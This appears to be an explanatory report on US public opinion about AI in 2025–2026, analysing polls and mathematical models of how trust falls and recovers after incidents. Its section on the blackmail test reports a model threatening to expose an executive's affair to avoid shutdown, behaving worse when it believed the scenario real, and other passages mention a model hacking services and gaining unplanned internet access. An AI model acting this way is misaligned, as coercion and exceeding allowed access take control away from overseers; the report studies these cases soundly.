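The growth in use is strong evidence that people are not abandoning AI. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), which used a nationally representative panel, also found that use grew during 2025. But growing use doesn't show that users are calm. In the Rutgers survey, 31% of employed adults said their job required AI, and 48% of daily users were worried about AI, almost the same as the 50% of all adults.

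Anger differs from panic in that angry people usually want somebody to stop causing a danger, rather than to get away from it themselves. Rising anger should therefore lead to protests and demands for laws more than to people closing their accounts, and 59% of the Rutgers respondents wanted strict regulation. The sample was not random, so changes in who took part could account for some of the 11-point rise, but a separate Gallup poll found a similar increase. The Next Web's *Stanford’s annual AI report finds a widening gap* reports that the share of Americans aged 14 to 29 in the Gallup poll who were angry about AI rose from 22% in 2025 to 31% in February and March 2026, while about half used AI at least weekly.

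Safety incidents are probably not the main reason young people are angrier about AI, because they were already angrier before the incidents of summer 2026. Gallup's researcher Zach Hrynowski blamed poorer prospects for entry-level workers, since the oldest of them, who were most exposed to the job market, were the angriest. Partisanship also matters. Overall confidence in AI to act in the public interest barely moved, at 46%, because Democrats and Republicans switched places as the more confident party.

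Anxiety rose again that September, according to Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026). Even then, a poll in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development rather than stop it.

### Do warnings of catastrophe crowd out other worries?

Some critics fear a different kind of overreaction, in which talk of extinction distracts people from harm that AI is already doing. Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* names wrongful arrests, surveillance and deepfake pornography as the real threat. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a *Nature* editorial that called narratives about existential risk "fearmongering".

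*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Each participant was randomly assigned to read nothing or to read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits. Participants then rated which outcomes AI could cause, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter. The table compares those who read about catastrophic risks with those who read nothing. "Clear" means that the result remained significant after correction for the number of hypotheses tested.

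| Rating | Experiment (2024) | Scale | Change | Clear? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| Likelihood of present harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
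| Likelihood of present harms | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of present harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | Borderline |
| Impact of present harms | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

The only sign of distraction is the fall in the May experiment, and it did not recur in June with a larger American sample. June's 95% confidence interval was roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a drop as large as May's. If anything, reading about catastrophe made people slightly more worried about present harms. All groups thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe.

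These experiments are good evidence that reading a few headlines about catastrophe doesn't make people care less about deepfakes or biased software. They don't test whether such warnings take legislators' and editors' time away from those problems. A reader can rate both dangers as serious, but a Senate committee with limited time has to choose which to discuss. The effects were small, about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, and Hoes and Gilardi measured them right after people had read the headlines. Months of coverage could have a larger effect, or people could get used to it.

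### The blackmail test on television

In May 2025 Anthropic released a 120-page safety report on a new model, Claude Opus 4. In one test that became famous, the researchers gave the model control of a fictional company's email. The emails showed that an executive was about to shut the model down and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. This was a detection event, since the scenario was invented and nobody was harmed.

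Anthropic published a fuller account that June, covering 16 models from several developers. In one version of the test, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed someone 96% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so 80% of the time. The researchers had deliberately removed the ethical options, for example by implying that the rest of the board could not be reached. They had not told any model to blackmail anyone, and they knew of no model that had done so in real use.

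Early headlines left much of this out. Nolan (2025), in *Anthropic’s new AI model threatened to reveal engineer’s affair*, mentioned the fictional setting only in the summary below the headline. The story reached a far larger audience that November through the CBS programme *60 Minutes*. Andrew Ng, the founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, criticised the coverage in *Why People Don’t Trust AI and What To Do About It*. He cited an article by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, and argued that reports had led many people to think the blackmail occurred naturally, when skilled researchers had worked hard to corner the model into it.

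The written version of CBS News' report, *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, gives more context than this suggests. It calls the test an "extreme stress test" at a "fake company", and adds that the model no longer attempted blackmail when Anthropic tested it again after making changes. It is more open to criticism for its drama, because it quotes the threat at length and repeats the researchers' description of activity inside the model as "panic".

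Ng is right that the 96% doesn't measure how often AI blackmails people in practice, because the setting was artificial. But the result is still meaningful. In a related experiment, Claude misbehaved more when it said the situation was real than when it said it was in a test, so the researchers had not simply asked a model to act out a story.

Critics also question Anthropic's motives. The computer scientist Cal Newport told PBS that AI companies, and Anthropic in particular, engage in "doom trolling" by telling customers how much devastation their products could cause. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment-science team who said the point of the exercise was to have results "visceral enough to land with people", especially policymakers. That is a good reason for outsiders to check the test, which they can do because Anthropic released the code.

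The best argument for publicising such results is that other companies might otherwise learn to keep theirs private. A commentary in Fortune (2025) called the safety report transparent and asked whether a backlash would discourage Anthropic's competitors from being as open. Publication also made later good news possible. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic traced the behaviour to internet text portraying AI as evil, and found that teaching the model why such conduct is wrong worked better than showing it examples of good conduct.

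There is no sign that the story turned the public against Anthropic. In Morning Consult's surveys, net trust in the company hardly changed over the year to April 2026. But most Americans had no opinion of Anthropic, and a yearly comparison would miss a few weeks of alarm. Ng gives no figures on what viewers came to believe. To find out, researchers could show some people the report with the words "fake company" and others the report without them, then ask both groups how often they think chatbots blackmail real users.

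## What did the AI safety incidents of 2026 do to public opinion?

The AI safety incidents of 2026 did not measurably change Americans' general opinion of AI. In Quinnipiac's polls, 55% in March and 53% in September expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. Fear of the most extreme dangers probably grew that September, but the evidence for this is weaker, and the growth coincided with an election campaign and several warnings from inside the AI companies.

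### From April to October

- In April, Anthropic restricted its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in hacking ability. It let selected organisations use the model to secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, but an unclear practical gain in finding them.
- On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (2026).
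- In mid-September, leaders of companies that build the most advanced models called for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that President Trump opposed the idea because he feared China would gain an advantage.
- From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. The company described the pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).
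- On 21 October, the developers of PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (2026) says security researchers had reported the flaws after audits that used AI models. Five days later, SC Media UK had seen successful attacks on a researcher's decoy servers but no mass exploitation.

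An OpenAI model also hacked several online services in 2026, including Hugging Face. This hack was the year's clearest safety incident, while Anthropic's restriction and the PHP fixes were closer to detection events. None of these events had a victim as easy to picture as Elaine Herzberg, so there was less reason to expect a sudden drop in trust like the one after the Tempe crash.

### The same question six months apart

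The Quinnipiac University Poll called its September result "little changed" from March. The March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points. If September's was the same, the margin on the change is about 4.7 points, so the real change was probably between a fall of seven points and a rise of three. Opinion may have soured, but not by much.

Quinnipiac published this result on 30 September and mentioned recent warnings about rogue AI agents, so people probably answered while the news was fresh. A drop in mid-September that lasted about a month, like the one after the Tempe crash, should have been visible in the poll.

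Most of the souring came earlier. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) gives figures for several questions it asked in both April 2025 and March 2026.

| Share of American adults | April 2025 | March 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expect more harm than good in daily life | 44% | 55% | 53% |
| Expect more good than harm | 38% | 34% | 34% |
| No opinion on harm and good | 18% | 11% | 13% |
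| Expect AI to reduce job opportunities | 56% | 70% | – |
| Think government does too little to regulate AI | 69% | 74% | – |
| Think AI's leaders do not represent their interests | 37% | 47% | – |
| Can trust AI's information most or almost all of the time | 22% | 21% | – |

The share of people expecting more harm rose by 11 points in 11 months. Part of the increase came from people who previously had no opinion, but the share also rose among those with an opinion, from 54% to 62%. The rise then stopped, just as alarming news became more frequent. If it had continued at the same rate, the overall share would have reached 61% by September.

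People came to expect more harm from AI over the same 11 months, but their trust in its answers hardly changed, probably because it had never been high.

### Two alarming figures with no earlier reading

In September, 73% of Quinnipiac's respondents were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Neither question was in the March poll, so these figures can't show that the events between the two polls made people more afraid or less trusting.

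Answers to similar questions suggest that much of this concern already existed in the spring. In March, a Quinnipiac University poll found that 80% were concerned about AI in general, including 38% who were very concerned. In September, the same share, 38%, were very concerned about human survival. The questions differ, but people who are already very worried about AI will probably say so whichever danger the interviewer names.

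Many people were also suspicious of the companies' motives. In mid-May, CBS News (2026) asked 2,064 adults why AI companies were encouraging people to use AI. The most common answers, at 78% each, were that the companies wanted to give themselves more power and to replace human workers. But 71% also thought the companies wanted scientific and medical advances. Someone who held both views in May might well have said in September that they had "not so much" trust in the companies' leaders, even if no model had misbehaved in between.

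Even after the warnings about rogue agents, 52% of respondents in September were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about AI agents acting on their own.

### What the spring panel adds

The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed the same people before Anthropic's April announcement and again in June and July. Their general view of AI and their demand for regulation had not clearly changed. They also had not heard more about AI. The share who had heard at least a moderate amount about it went from 78% to 76%, and the share who had heard "a great deal" fell from 27% to 23%.

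This result counts against the idea that the April announcement at least got the public's attention. News about Mythos Preview may have reached mainly people who already followed AI, or interest may have risen in April and faded by June. The second wave ended on 19 July, so it does not measure the reaction to OpenAI's pauses or the September warnings.

Reported use of AI fell between the two waves. The share using it almost every day dropped from 22% to 16%, and the share who had not used it in the past month rose from 16% to 21%. Daily use fell in every age group, so students' summer holidays can't be the whole explanation. However, Rutgers found that 27% used AI daily in July, and that the share who had ever used a major AI tool had risen greatly since 2024. Even if the fall is real, the April announcement probably didn't cause it, because people had heard no more about AI than before.

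### Did worry jump in September?

YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) is the strongest sign that public opinion changed in September. In its poll, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks "very serious". YouGov also found that liberals were more worried about AI ending humanity that month than in 2023, and Reuters reported record anxiety about AI.

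"Risks" is a broad word, though, and people who call the risks very serious may be thinking of losing their jobs, not of rogue agents. The result is therefore as consistent with a growing fear of unemployment as with a reaction to safety incidents.

Some of the difference between the September figures and earlier ones may also come from who was asked. The Economist/YouGov (2026) interviewed 1,401 registered voters on 18–21 September, but in late August it interviewed 1,592 adult citizens, whether or not they were registered. This change is unlikely to explain a large rise. If a quarter of adult citizens are not registered, registered voters would have to be 20 points more worried than unregistered citizens for the change of sample alone to produce a five-point rise.

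YouGov published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* after a week of public warnings about AI in September. Britain had no midterm elections that autumn, so the American midterm campaign can't be the only reason people grew more worried. But worry may have started growing long before the warnings, as it did in the United States.

### Why 64% is not a fall from 71%

In May, YouGov found that 71% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults on 24–28 September, 64% thought so, according to *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026). The lower figure doesn't prove that people became more comfortable with the pace, which would be strange after a summer of incidents and warnings. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) helps to explain the difference.

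| Poll | Date (2026) | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure | Too fast, among those with a view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% | 75% |
| YouGov | May | 71% | 27% | 2% | none | 71% |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 64% | 27% | 8% | none | 65% |

Pew counted people who were not sure, and the other two polls reported none. The share answering "too fast" rises and then falls across the three polls, but it falls steadily if the unsure respondents are excluded. Because the pattern depends on how the "not sure" answers are treated, the polls are weak evidence of a trend.

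The share who thought AI was moving too slowly is another sign that the polls are not comparable. It was 2% in both earlier polls and 8% in September, and the share wanting faster AI is unlikely to have quadrupled in those months. The September question was about AI technology "in the U.S.", which may have made some respondents think of the race with China. YouGov also uses an opt-in panel, while AP-NORC draws a probability sample.

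The share of Democrats saying AI was developing too fast barely changed, from 77% in May to 76% in September. Among Republicans it fell from 68% to 54%, which accounts for almost all of the difference between the polls. The mention of the United States could explain this, because Republicans care more than Democrats about competing with other countries on AI. Some Republicans may also have changed their minds because Trump had just spoken out against a slowdown. Pollsters would have to repeat one of the questions with the same wording to tell these explanations apart.

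The polls also conflict on age. In May, people aged 65 and over were the most likely to think AI was moving too fast (79%), and adults under 30 the least likely (64%). In September, adults under 30 were more concerned than those over 60, according to Ortutay and Sanders. Differences between the polls are at least as likely to explain this as a change in young people's views over the summer.

### Demand for rules was already high

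In Quinnipiac's September poll, 91% of Americans thought it important for the country to set guardrails for AI systems, and 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. Asked what American companies should do, 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down.

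AP-NORC's respondents had similar priorities. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said it about competing with China, which was Trump's main argument against slowing down.

The incidents may not have caused these majorities. In March, more people already wanted the government to restrict AI than to promote it, according to CBS News (2026), and 74% told Quinnipiac that the government was not doing enough to regulate it.

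People may have been asking for something they did not expect to get. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) found that in May, 67% of Americans doubted that government policy would make sure AI was used appropriately, and that these doubters were especially likely to think AI would eliminate jobs. In the September AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither.

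### Does attention move before attitudes?

One hypothesis that fits these results is that an incident first gets people to pay attention, then makes them think the danger is more serious and want rules against it. Their general attitude to AI would change later, if at all.

There is a simple reason to expect general attitudes to lag. People who are asked whether AI does more harm than good have many things to consider, including jobs, privacy, children, medicine and their own use of chatbots. As a rough model, treat the change in overall opinion, *G*, as a weighted average of the changes in the separate worries:

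$$\Delta G=\sum_i w_i\,\Delta_i$$

Here *Δᵢ* is the change in one worry and *wᵢ* is its weight in overall opinion, and the weights sum to 1. Suppose worry about losing control of AI has a weight of 0.1. If it rises by 20 points and nothing else changes, overall opinion worsens by only two points, less than half the smallest change that Quinnipiac's two polls could reliably detect. The weight would have to be nearly 0.25 for the polls to reliably detect a 20-point rise.

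It probably matters less than that to most voters. In the poll Jain described, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct. Only about one in 14 of them ranked AI among their two most important issues, compared with about one in 18 other voters, so expecting extinction had almost no bearing on how important voters considered the issue.

A November 2026 study of posts on Weibo, a Chinese social network, also found that a surge of deepfakes changed what people discussed but not their overall stance on AI. The finding fits the hypothesis, but people who post about AI are not typical of the public, and a surge of deepfakes is a different kind of incident from a model hacking a website.

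The American polls only partly support the hypothesis. General attitudes stayed flat, as it predicts, and YouGov's report of rising concern suggests that people came to see the danger as more serious. But the Annenberg panel found no rise in attention after April, and demand for rules was already too high to tell whether it grew. Polls like these also make the hypothesis hard to refute, because a small effect on general attitudes would look the same as no effect.

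A fairer test would be to ask the same people all four kinds of question before and after an event. When the questions come from separate polls, differences between pollsters can easily be mistaken for differences between attitudes. The hypothesis would pass this test if attention and perceived severity rose while overall opinion did not change, and overall opinion then worsened over the following months.

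### What else could explain the polls?

Fear for jobs best explains why opinion soured before March. The share of respondents expecting fewer jobs rose by 14 points between Quinnipiac's first two polls, and the share of workers concerned that AI would make their own jobs obsolete rose from 21% to 30%. Fear for jobs explains fear of extinction less well, since losing a job and losing control of AI are very different dangers.

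It is hard to tell from age differences how much jobs matter, because polls conflict on which age group is most worried about losing them. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 81% of Generation Z expected fewer jobs, more than any older generation. In the CBS News poll two months later, 57% of adults under 30 expected fewer jobs, the lowest share of any age group.

The election campaign may have made people more worried by keeping AI in the news. Data centres featured in major races, and in the AP-NORC poll 67% of adults disapproved of how Trump was handling AI. Democrats who dislike the president have a reason to call AI's risks serious regardless of how any model behaves. This could explain part of the party gap in YouGov's September poll, but it can't explain the growing worry in Britain.

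The effects of warnings from prominent people are harder to separate from those of incidents. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and the industry's calls for a slowdown both came in September, close to the start of OpenAI's second pause. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, a few headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, even without an incident. But insiders may have spoken out because of what they had seen models do, in which case the incidents affected public opinion indirectly, through those warnings.

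Opinion may also have had little room to get worse. This is plausible for trust in company leaders, since only 3% of Quinnipiac's respondents trusted them a lot and 21% had some trust, and for the demand for guardrails, where only 9% of people were left to persuade. But it can't explain why the main question about harm stayed flat. The share of adults expecting harm had just risen by 11 points, and it still had room to rise in March, when 45% either expected more good than harm or had no opinion.

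Finally, the timing of the polls makes it hard to isolate the effect of any one event. The Economist/YouGov interviews began two days before OpenAI's second pause and ended a day after it started. AP-NORC conducted all of its interviews during the pause, but the warnings of mid-September were also recent, so its results can't separate the effects of the two. Quinnipiac's polls were six months apart, with an incident, a campaign and much other AI news between them. The effects of an alarming event and a reassuring one could have cancelled out.

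The October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos did not overlap with the pause, but its interviews ended on 13 October, eight days before the emergency fixes to PHP, the software behind most of the web. The 73% of respondents who saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems had not yet heard that researchers using AI had found critical flaws in PHP.

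## How can trust be modelled over several years?

In a simple model of trust over several years, each incident lowers trust, each reported success raises it a little, and between events it drifts back towards a baseline. Models like this can show how the effects of incidents add up and which quantities matter most. They can't yet forecast public trust in AI, because no one appears to have fitted such a model to polls on the subject.

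### Losses that fade

Let *T* be the percentage of people who trust a company's AI systems in a given month. Then

$$T_{t+1}=T_t+k\,(b-T_t)-L\,I_t+G\,S_t$$

Here *b* is baseline trust, and *k* is the share of the gap between trust and the baseline that closes each month. *I* is the number of incidents that month, and *S* is the number of reported successes, such as successful defences. Each incident lowers trust by *L* points, and each success raises it by *G* points.

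Suppose, with invented numbers, that the baseline is 40%, *k* is 0.05, *L* is 10 and *G* is 1. An incident lowers trust from 40% to 30%. Trust regains half a percentage point in the next month and slightly less in each month after that. The gap to the baseline shrinks by 5% a month, so it halves in about 13.5 months (ln 0.5 / ln 0.95).

At that speed, people have not got over one incident when the next arrives a year later. A single incident lowers trust by 10 points at first, 9.5 a month later, 9.0 the month after, and so on, which adds up to 10/0.05 = 200 "point-months". One incident a year therefore lowers average trust by 200/12, or 16.7 points. A success is worth 20 point-months, so four a year return 6.7 points, and trust averages 30%. In general,

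$$\bar T=b-\frac{L\,i-G\,s}{k}$$

where *i* and *s* are the average numbers of incidents and successes a month.

Ten successes offset one incident in this example, because *L* is ten times *G*. The ratio doesn't depend on *k*, but only because good and bad news fade at the same speed. If good news faded twice as fast, it would take twenty successes. For people who didn't know the danger existed, news of a successful defence might lower trust, which would make *G* negative.

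Trust also swings widely around the average. If the incidents come exactly a year apart, trust is about 25% just after each one and 35% just before the next. Trust would be about eight points lower in a poll taken one month after an incident than in one taken eleven months after it, even though nothing about the company had changed.

The recovery rate *k* matters as much as the size of the loss, but a few polls can't establish it reliably. After Three Mile Island, supporters of new nuclear plants regained 72% of their lost lead in about four months, which implies a *k* of 0.27. Their lead then shrank again, and the net recovery after nine months was 44%, implying a *k* of 0.06. If trust fell ten points after each incident, one incident a year would lower average trust by about 3 points at the first rate and by more than 13 at the second.

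The equation is flawed because every incident lowers trust by 10 points, however little trust is left. Without any successes, 2.4 incidents a year would bring average trust to zero, and three would make it negative. The model can only make sense for rare, famous incidents.

*Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) uses an equation of nearly the same form to model the trust of people clearing a table with a robot. A person's next level of trust is the current level times a multiplier, plus a constant. The multiplier and the constant both depend on whether the robot picked up the object, failed, or had to be stopped. In this form, the example above is 0.95*T* + 2 in a quiet month and 0.95*T* − 8 in a month with an incident. Trust in the robot rose gradually with its successes and fell with its failures. But the people at the table saw each success, while the public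 sees nothing in a quiet month.

### Counting successes and failures

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, treat trust as a running count of experience. Each person has an amount of positive experience, *p*, and of negative experience, *n*. Trust is the positive share:

$$T=\frac{p}{p+n}$$

A success adds *w*ₛ to *p*, and a failure adds *w*_f to *n*. Mathematicians call this a Beta model because *p* and *n* define a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how likely each level of trust is, from 0 to 1. The formula gives the curve's average. As experience accumulates, the curve gets narrower and each new event moves it less.

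For example, suppose someone starts with *p* = 6 and *n* = 4, and a failure counts two and a half times as much as a success (*w*ₛ = 1 and *w*_f = 2.5).

| Experience so far | Trust | After one more success | After one more failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.0% | 63.6% | 48.0% |
| 90 successes and 10 failures | 76.8% | 77.0% | 75.3% |

The first failure costs 12 points, but the same failure after a hundred tasks costs only 1.5. Trust eventually settles at

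$$\frac{r\,w_s}{r\,w_s+(1-r)\,w_f}$$

where *r* is the system's success rate. A system that is right 90% of the time ends up with 78% trust in this example, and one that is right 70% of the time with 48%. People would trust both less than their records deserve.

A success can change trust more than a failure does, even when failures carry more weight. Someone who starts with *p* = 2 and *n* = 8 has 20% trust. A success raises it to 27%, while a failure lowers it only to 16%, because there was little trust to lose. This resembles the earlier result that people learn more from an AI's successes when they expect it to fail.

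Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people, with an average age of 24, who spent about an hour steering four simulated drones. The drones reported threats in the images they captured, and were right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. Participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. Guo and Yang predicted each person's ratings from the other 38 people's data, that person's first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that. The typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models.

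This is good evidence that the model describes many individuals who watch a machine closely, but weaker evidence that it can forecast, because it received a fresh trust rating every ten trials. When the gap between ratings grew to 25 trials, the error rose to 0.085. Guo and Yang also didn't compare the model with the simplest guess, that trust stays wherever the person last reported it. The model did not fit some participants at all. The trust of a few "oscillators" swung up and down throughout, and four people reported very low trust almost regardless of what the drones did.

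After trust falls, it recovers with time in the first model, even if nobody learns anything new, whereas in the Beta model it recovers only with new successes. After twenty safe years, an accident would still lower trust by 10 points in the first model, but would barely lower it in the Beta model if people had counted every safe day as a success.

Neither extreme is very plausible for public trust, but a simple way to combine them is to let *p* and *n* drift back each month towards their starting values. Suppose those values are 4 and 6, which gives the same 40% baseline as before, and each incident adds 10/3 to *n*. The first incident then lowers trust to 30%. If two more follow immediately, trust falls to 24% and then 20%. Trust can't become negative, and it still recovers in quiet months.

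Guo and Yang assume that people see each result immediately, which is rarely true of the public. Later Beta models make different assumptions about when and how people learn. *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* (2024) updates trust at every step of a task instead of only at the end. *TIP* (2023) is closer to public trust because people also learn from each other. When a teammate says how much they trust a robot, the listener adjusts their own trust based on how it differs from the teammate's. The model assumes that teammates report their trust truthfully. Among the public, even honest people may distort the message, as in the experiment where messages about nuclear energy became more negative each time someone passed them on.

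### When controversy feeds itself

In both models so far, incidents come from outside the model, but in *Stability of AI Governance Systems* (Lai, Liang and Huang, 2026), one controversy can lead to the next. This model tracks trust in the AI systems that governments use, for example to allocate health care or welfare, and the controversy people perceive around those systems. It does not measure whether the systems are actually harmful or unfair.

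Each person *i* has a level of trust between 0 and 2, which changes at every step:

$$T_{i,t+1}=a_i\sum_j W_{ij}\,T_{j,t}+(1-a_i)\,T_{i,1}-r_i\,C_{i,t}$$

The first term is social influence. *W* records how much attention each person pays to each of the others, and *a* is how easily the person is influenced. The second term pulls people back towards their initial trust, or predisposition. The third is the reaction to controversy, *C*, which lowers trust more in people with a high *r*. If everyone is alike, this model reduces to the first model, with initial trust as the baseline, 1 − *a* as the recovery rate, and controversy in place of incidents.

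Controversy has its own equation:

$$C_{i,t+1}=\mu+\sum_{s=0}^{t}\gamma^{\,t-s}\left(\alpha\,T_{i,s}+\beta\,C_{i,s}\right)$$

Some controversy, *μ*, arises regardless of what happened before. The number *β* is how much new controversy each unit of old controversy creates, and *γ* is the share of the accumulated memory that survives each step. The term with *α* makes controversy grow with trust.

Lai and colleagues adapted this equation from the Hawkes process, a model of events that make further events more likely for a while. Their version leaves out randomness and follows only the average intensity of controversy. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) applies the Hawkes process to cyberattacks, which tend to come in bursts.

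The main result is a condition for recovery. Suppose a scandal pushes trust and controversy away from their usual levels. Each step multiplies the deviations by a fixed table of numbers, or matrix. If everyone is alike, and has values near the middle of those Lai and colleagues simulated, the matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix}a&-r\\ \alpha&\gamma+\beta\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.65&-0.03\\0.005&0.90\end{pmatrix}$$

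Any deviation is a mixture of two patterns, one that shrinks to about 65% of its size at each step and one that shrinks to about 90%. The larger factor, about 0.9, is the matrix's spectral radius, *ρ*. Some matrices produce waves instead, and *ρ* then describes how fast the waves grow or shrink. Every shock eventually fades if *ρ* is below 1, but almost any small disturbance keeps growing if *ρ* is above 1.

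In the example, trust would recover quickly if the controversy ended. The controversy lasts much longer and keeps pulling trust down. This is what Lai and colleagues mean when they describe a system as dominated by memory. The condition for recovery is then close to

$$\gamma+\beta<1$$

After each step, a share *γ* of the old controversy remains and a share *β* comes back as new controversy. If the two shares add up to more than 1, controversy grows. In the simulations, recovery failed once *β* passed about 0.50 with *γ* at 0.5, and once *γ* passed about 0.70 with *β* at 0.3, consistent with this rule.

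Recovery slows sharply as *ρ* approaches 1. A shock shrinks to 37% of its original size in −1/ln *ρ* steps, which is about 9.5 steps when *ρ* is 0.90 and about 50 when it is 0.98. When *ρ* is 1.02, the shock grows instead, doubling every 35 steps.

The shape of the social network made little difference to this limit. Lai and colleagues compared ten people who listened to each other at random, ten split between two echo chambers, and ten in a star, where most people listened mainly to one central person. Trust recovered under almost the same conditions in all three, although the average gap in trust between two groups was about 0.11 in the echo chambers and 0.01 in the random network. They also proved that *ρ* stays close to *γ* + *β* in any network if memory is sufficiently stronger than social influence.

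This result depends on a modelling choice. People in the model influence each other's trust directly, but each person's sense of controversy depends only on their own past trust and past sense of controversy, so news of a scandal doesn't spread from person to person. Since slow recovery comes almost entirely from controversy, a network that carries only trust was unlikely to affect it much. Echo chambers might matter a lot more if rumours also spread through the network.

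### High trust can be fragile

Lai and colleagues conclude that high trust can be fragile and low trust stable. People's initial trust affects where trust settles, but not how fast it recovers from a shock. In the example where everyone is alike, a population with an initial trust of 1.9 and a *γ* + *β* of 0.98 settles at about 1.65, and a shock takes about 48 steps to shrink to 37% of its size. A population with an initial trust of 0.3 and a *γ* + *β* of 0.90 settles at about 0.26, and a shock takes about 9 steps to shrink to 37% of its size.

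So a government can learn little from a poll showing high trust about how well that trust would survive a scandal. But in this model the level of trust and the speed of recovery are not fully independent. Where controversy lasts longer, more of it accumulates, and trust settles lower. With an initial trust of 1 and *γ* fixed at 0.5, raising *β* from 0.40 to 0.48 lowers the settled level from 0.95 to 0.77. At 0.49 it is 0.55. Just short of the limit, trust falls outside the scale of 0 to 2, as Lai and colleagues found in their own simulations. A fall in average trust could therefore be a warning that recovery is getting slower.

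No poll has tested either conclusion. To test them, researchers would need to compare how fast trust recovers from similar incidents in a high-trust country such as Singapore and a low-trust one such as the United States. Even a fast recovery would not show that people were right to trust the system again. Lai and colleagues point out that trust can recover because officials repaired the harm or because the people who suffered it stopped complaining.

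The model's most questionable assumption is that higher trust feeds controversy. Lai and colleagues argue that people who expect nearly perfect automation react more strongly when it fails. But the assumption oddly implies that when trust falls after a scandal, the lower trust reduces controversy, which then lets trust recover.

One could equally assume that distrustful people look for scandals and share them, so that lower trust creates more controversy. The choice between these assumptions matters when the link between trust and controversy is strong. In the example where everyone is alike and *γ* + *β* is 0.90, an *α* of 0.5 gives a *ρ* of 0.80, and a shock shrinks to 37% of its initial size in about 4.5 steps. With an *α* of −0.5, *ρ* is 0.95 and the same shrinkage takes 19.5 steps. If *α* were below about −1.17, trust would not recover at all, even though *γ* + *β* is less than 1. A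 negative *α* has some support from the earlier finding that people who distrusted the nuclear industry judged bad news to be more informative.

With a strong positive *α*, trust could also rise and fall in cycles. Lai and colleagues suggest looking for such cycles in long records of trust in institutions. In the example, an *α* of 1 gives a cycle of about 41 steps, but the waves shrink by more than a fifth at each step, so the second would be too small to notice. The renewed fall in support for nuclear power in late 1979 looks a little like such a wave, though the presidential commission's report, published around the same time, is a simpler explanation.

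Lai and colleagues cite the asymmetry principle, but their equations include only the weaker claim that controversy lowers trust. Because the model is linear, a fall in controversy raises trust by exactly as much as an equal rise lowers it. The first model in this section is also linear, but it can represent the asymmetry because it gives incidents and successes effects of different sizes.

Linearity also means that no shock, however large, can make a stable system unstable. Only a change in the parameters can do that, such as the rise in *γ* if a social network started recommending old scandals to its users. The model therefore can't describe a single accident so bad that trust never returns, which may be the disaster people worry about most.

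Finally, the models' numbers don't estimate real quantities. In the network simulations, Lai and colleagues added 0.45 to the controversy at one step. If everyone is alike and the values are middling, this lowers trust by about 0.02 on the scale from 0 to 2, or about one point on a 100-point scale. People would have to react about ten times as strongly for trust to fall ten points. A step also has no fixed length, so 9.5 steps could be 9.5 days or 9.5 years.

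### Does trust return to a baseline?

In both the first model and the one by Lai and colleagues, people's trust returns to a fixed level. Researchers can test this by surveying the same people at least three times. Suppose a woman rates her trust in an institution as 3 in one survey and 5 in the next. The best guess for her third answer is 5 if she has changed her mind, but 4, the average, if she has a settled view and her answers vary around it.

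Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, turned this into a statistical test:

$$\text{expected third answer}=c+\varphi\,\beta\,y_2+(1-\varphi)\,\beta\,y_1$$

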